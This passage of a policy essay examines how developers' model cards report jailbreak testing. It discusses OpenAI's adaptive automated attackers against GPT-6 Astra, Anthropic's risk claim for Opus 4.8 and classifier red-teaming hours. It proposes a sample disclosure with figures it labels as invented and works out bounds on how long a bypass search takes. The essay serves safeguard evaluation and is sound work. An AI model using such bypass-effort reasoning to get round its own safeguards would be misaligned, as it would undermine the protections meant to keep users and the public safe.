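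Another test in the card comes closer to an evasion-cost curve. Automated attackers converse with Astra and adapt to its replies, and OpenAI reports how often the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts, for different values of *n*. The results show how resistance falls as an attacker makes more attempts. However, the test measures attempts instead of time and covers only the model's own refusals.

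Anthropic's claim is about risk, which is what the public most wants to know about. Claims about risk are also the hardest to support, because they need something like an uplift model to connect the safeguards with people's behaviour. The claim doesn't define what level of risk counts as low. Anthropic also concludes that Opus 4.8's abilities don't exceed those of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is informative only to readers who know how dangerous that model is.

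The statement about the classifiers is narrower and easier to check. It gives the total hours and what counted as a bypass, but readers can't tell from it which adversaries the red-teamers resembled.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its section on alignment to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to jailbreak tests. OpenAI could build it into the claim by naming the tester, the effort, the access and the adversary. With invented figures, a pass for Astra might read:

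> We hired twelve contractors for their record of breaking AI safeguards. Each spent 150 hours trying to get GPT-6 Astra to help with cyberattacks, with all the safeguards in the released product active. The contractors had a full description of the safeguards, and we replaced any account that our systems banned. None found a general bypass. This is evidence about people who work alone, have less than $30,000 and are no better than the contractors at getting past safeguards. We did not test whether an organised group or a state could succeed.

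This version lets readers do their own calculation. The contractors worked for a total of 1,800 hours without finding a bypass. If a bypass were equally likely in any hour, that result would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an average search time of less than about 600 hours. If the average were exactly 600 hours, one equally skilled adversary working for 150 hours would still have a 22 percent chance of finding a bypass.

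If a developer named the adversaries it didn't test against, a regulator would know to ask what else protects against them. The developer might worry that naming them would invite them to attack, but a state's hackers would probably try a powerful model anyway.
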